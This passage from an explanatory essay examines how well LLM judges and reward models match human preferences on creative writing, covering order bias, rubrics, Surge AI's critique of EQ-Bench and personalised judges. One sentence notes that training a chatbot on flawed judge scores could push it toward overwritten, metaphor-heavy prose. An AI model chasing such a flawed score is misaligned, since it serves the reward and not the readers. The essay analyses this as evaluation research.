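The three reward models that reason in writing before they decide averaged 64.6% over both languages, about 12 points above the score-only models. Ying and colleagues instead compare these averages with 81.8%, which gives a lead of 29 points, but that figure is a single model's result in English. The score-only average is also doubtful, because one of the four models was designed for mathematics and two have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which is probably a copying error. On LitBench, a trained judge's accuracy fell from 78% to 72% when it reasoned before deciding,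 so it isn't clear that reasoning helps with fiction.

Accuracy also varied greatly by genre, but some of that variation is noise. Score-only models ranged from 18.2% to 81.8% on Chinese poems, which is consistent with two and nine correct answers out of 11. On English scripts, 13 of the 14 general models sided with the annotators less than half the time. That result is harder to dismiss as noise, although it seems to rest on only 23 pairs. A panel of judges, like the seven in Mazur's first version, corrects individual mistakes but not mistakes that most of its members share.

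The preferred English texts were still longer on average, at 1,450 words versus 840 for the rejected ones, though the medians were closer, at about 960 and 790. A judge that simply favored longer texts would therefore have had some advantage.

The preferences come from 11 annotators, only four of whom judged English. They had eight hours of training on a shared rubric, which for fiction included whether the author "shows" rather than tells. The consensual assessment technique forbids such training. An automated judge that matched these annotators perfectly would have learned to apply a rubric, though a fairly thoughtful one.

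### Newer judges, and a simple check

In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) had newer models judge 526 of these pairs twice, swapping the order of the texts the second time. A judge that picks the first text both times has chosen a different text each time, so exactly one of its two verdicts is right. The last column below excludes those pairs, assuming that every verdict named a winner.

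| Judge | Matches with annotators | Choice changed with order | Matches when choice stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash looks mediocre overall, but on the 38% of pairs where it gave the same verdict both times, it agreed with the annotators 72% of the time. Anyone who uses such a judge should ask twice and treat a changed verdict as a tie. However, consistency doesn't guarantee good judgment, since Kimi K2.6 was the most consistent judge in the table and hardly better than chance.

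Giving the judges a rubric made almost no difference on creative writing, where average accuracy stayed at about 58%. For one set of research reports, a rubric raised average accuracy from 55% to 71%. A judge can look for specific content when the criterion is "covers the main studies", but still has to do nearly all of the judging when it is "is original".

The test included GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4, all from 2026, but no Claude or Gemini model and none of the strongest models of late 2026. The only results for Claude and Gemini as judges of these pairs are from 2025. Newer models may judge writing better, though GPT-5.2's result shows that general ability doesn't guarantee it.

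### Four metaphors in five sentences

Surge AI reports that EQ-Bench's scoring agreed with its own expert writers "as little as 43% of the time". Random choices would agree 50% of the time. Surge AI doesn't give the number of comparisons. With 100, the 95% interval would run from 33% to 53% and include chance, while with 1,000 it would run from 40% to 46%. "As little as" also suggests that 43% was the lowest of several figures. Surge AI also doesn't report how often its experts agreed with one another, which would show how well any judge could have done.

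Its example is more persuasive than the percentage it reports. A user asked for a short story about moving from high school to college, in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. The model then ranked second on EQ-Bench wrote a story with four metaphors in its first five sentences, which one expert called "excessive to the point of parody". The story also ended years after college, when the narrator had a law degree and an ex-wife. Several experts compared it with Gemini 3 Flash's version, and all of them preferred Gemini's.

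The automated judge chose the overwritten story. It favoured Gemini's story by two plus signs for avoiding "poetic overload" and by one for avoiding verbosity, but it gave the other story 28 plus signs across seven criteria, including coherence and following instructions. If the verdict were a simple sum, poetic overload would have to count about 14 times as much as any other criterion for Gemini to win. Training a chatbot on these scores could therefore encourage it to add more metaphors, even though the rubric penalises poetic overload.

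In a second example, a distraught mother wanted help with a text message to her partner. The automated judge praised one answer for its "clear organization, transitions, and varied sentence structure", which are odd qualities to praise in a text message. Surge AI's expert thought the answer was insulting and too formal, and noticed that it contradicted the prompt about where the children would live.

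Surge AI chose these examples, and it has an interest in the conclusion because it sells human judgement. Microsoft used Surge AI's raters to compare its model MAI-Thinking-1 with others on 1,276 tasks. Paech doesn't seem to have published a reply. Surge AI could settle much of the question by releasing the pairs behind its 43% figure, so anyone could run current judges on them.

### A judge for one reader

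The same automated judge can assess writing for different audiences if it has enough information about them. Fein and colleagues tried instructions on general models that asked either which story was better or which would get more upvotes on Reddit. A general model's training data probably includes a great deal of writing by Reddit's users but nothing about one particular reader's taste.

Training a judge from scratch on one person's choices is impractical. At 240 words a minute, reading a pair of 550-word stories takes about four and a half minutes, so reading 43,827 pairs would take more than 3,300 hours. It is more realistic to start with a judge trained on a group's choices and adjust a few weights, as Fradkin and colleagues proposed for Arena's voters. Fein and colleagues' statistical analysis predicted 61% of Reddit voters' choices using only 32 features of the stories. A fantasy reader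 who enjoys long accounts of an invented world could give that feature a positive weight, where Reddit's voters gave it a negative one.

In Fradkin and colleagues' simulation, 40 votes were enough to learn a lot about preferences. Casting that many votes on short stories would take about three hours of reading, but a preference for irony may be harder to learn than one for tables.

A personal judge must be tested on choices that weren't used to build it, and it should predict them better than the group's judge does. The reader's consistency limits how accurate it can be. If a reader makes the same choice 80% of the time when shown a pair again, a judge can predict at most 89% of that reader's choices, by the earlier formula. The judge would also score each story alone, so repetition across stories would need a separate check, like the count of repeated openings by Roongta and colleagues.

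Past votes don't show everything a reader wants. If Mina's father had spent years choosing strange, unsettling stories for himself, a judge fitted to those choices would pick the lighthouse keeper story. He would have to tell the judge that the listener is four, is moving house tomorrow and needs to sleep.
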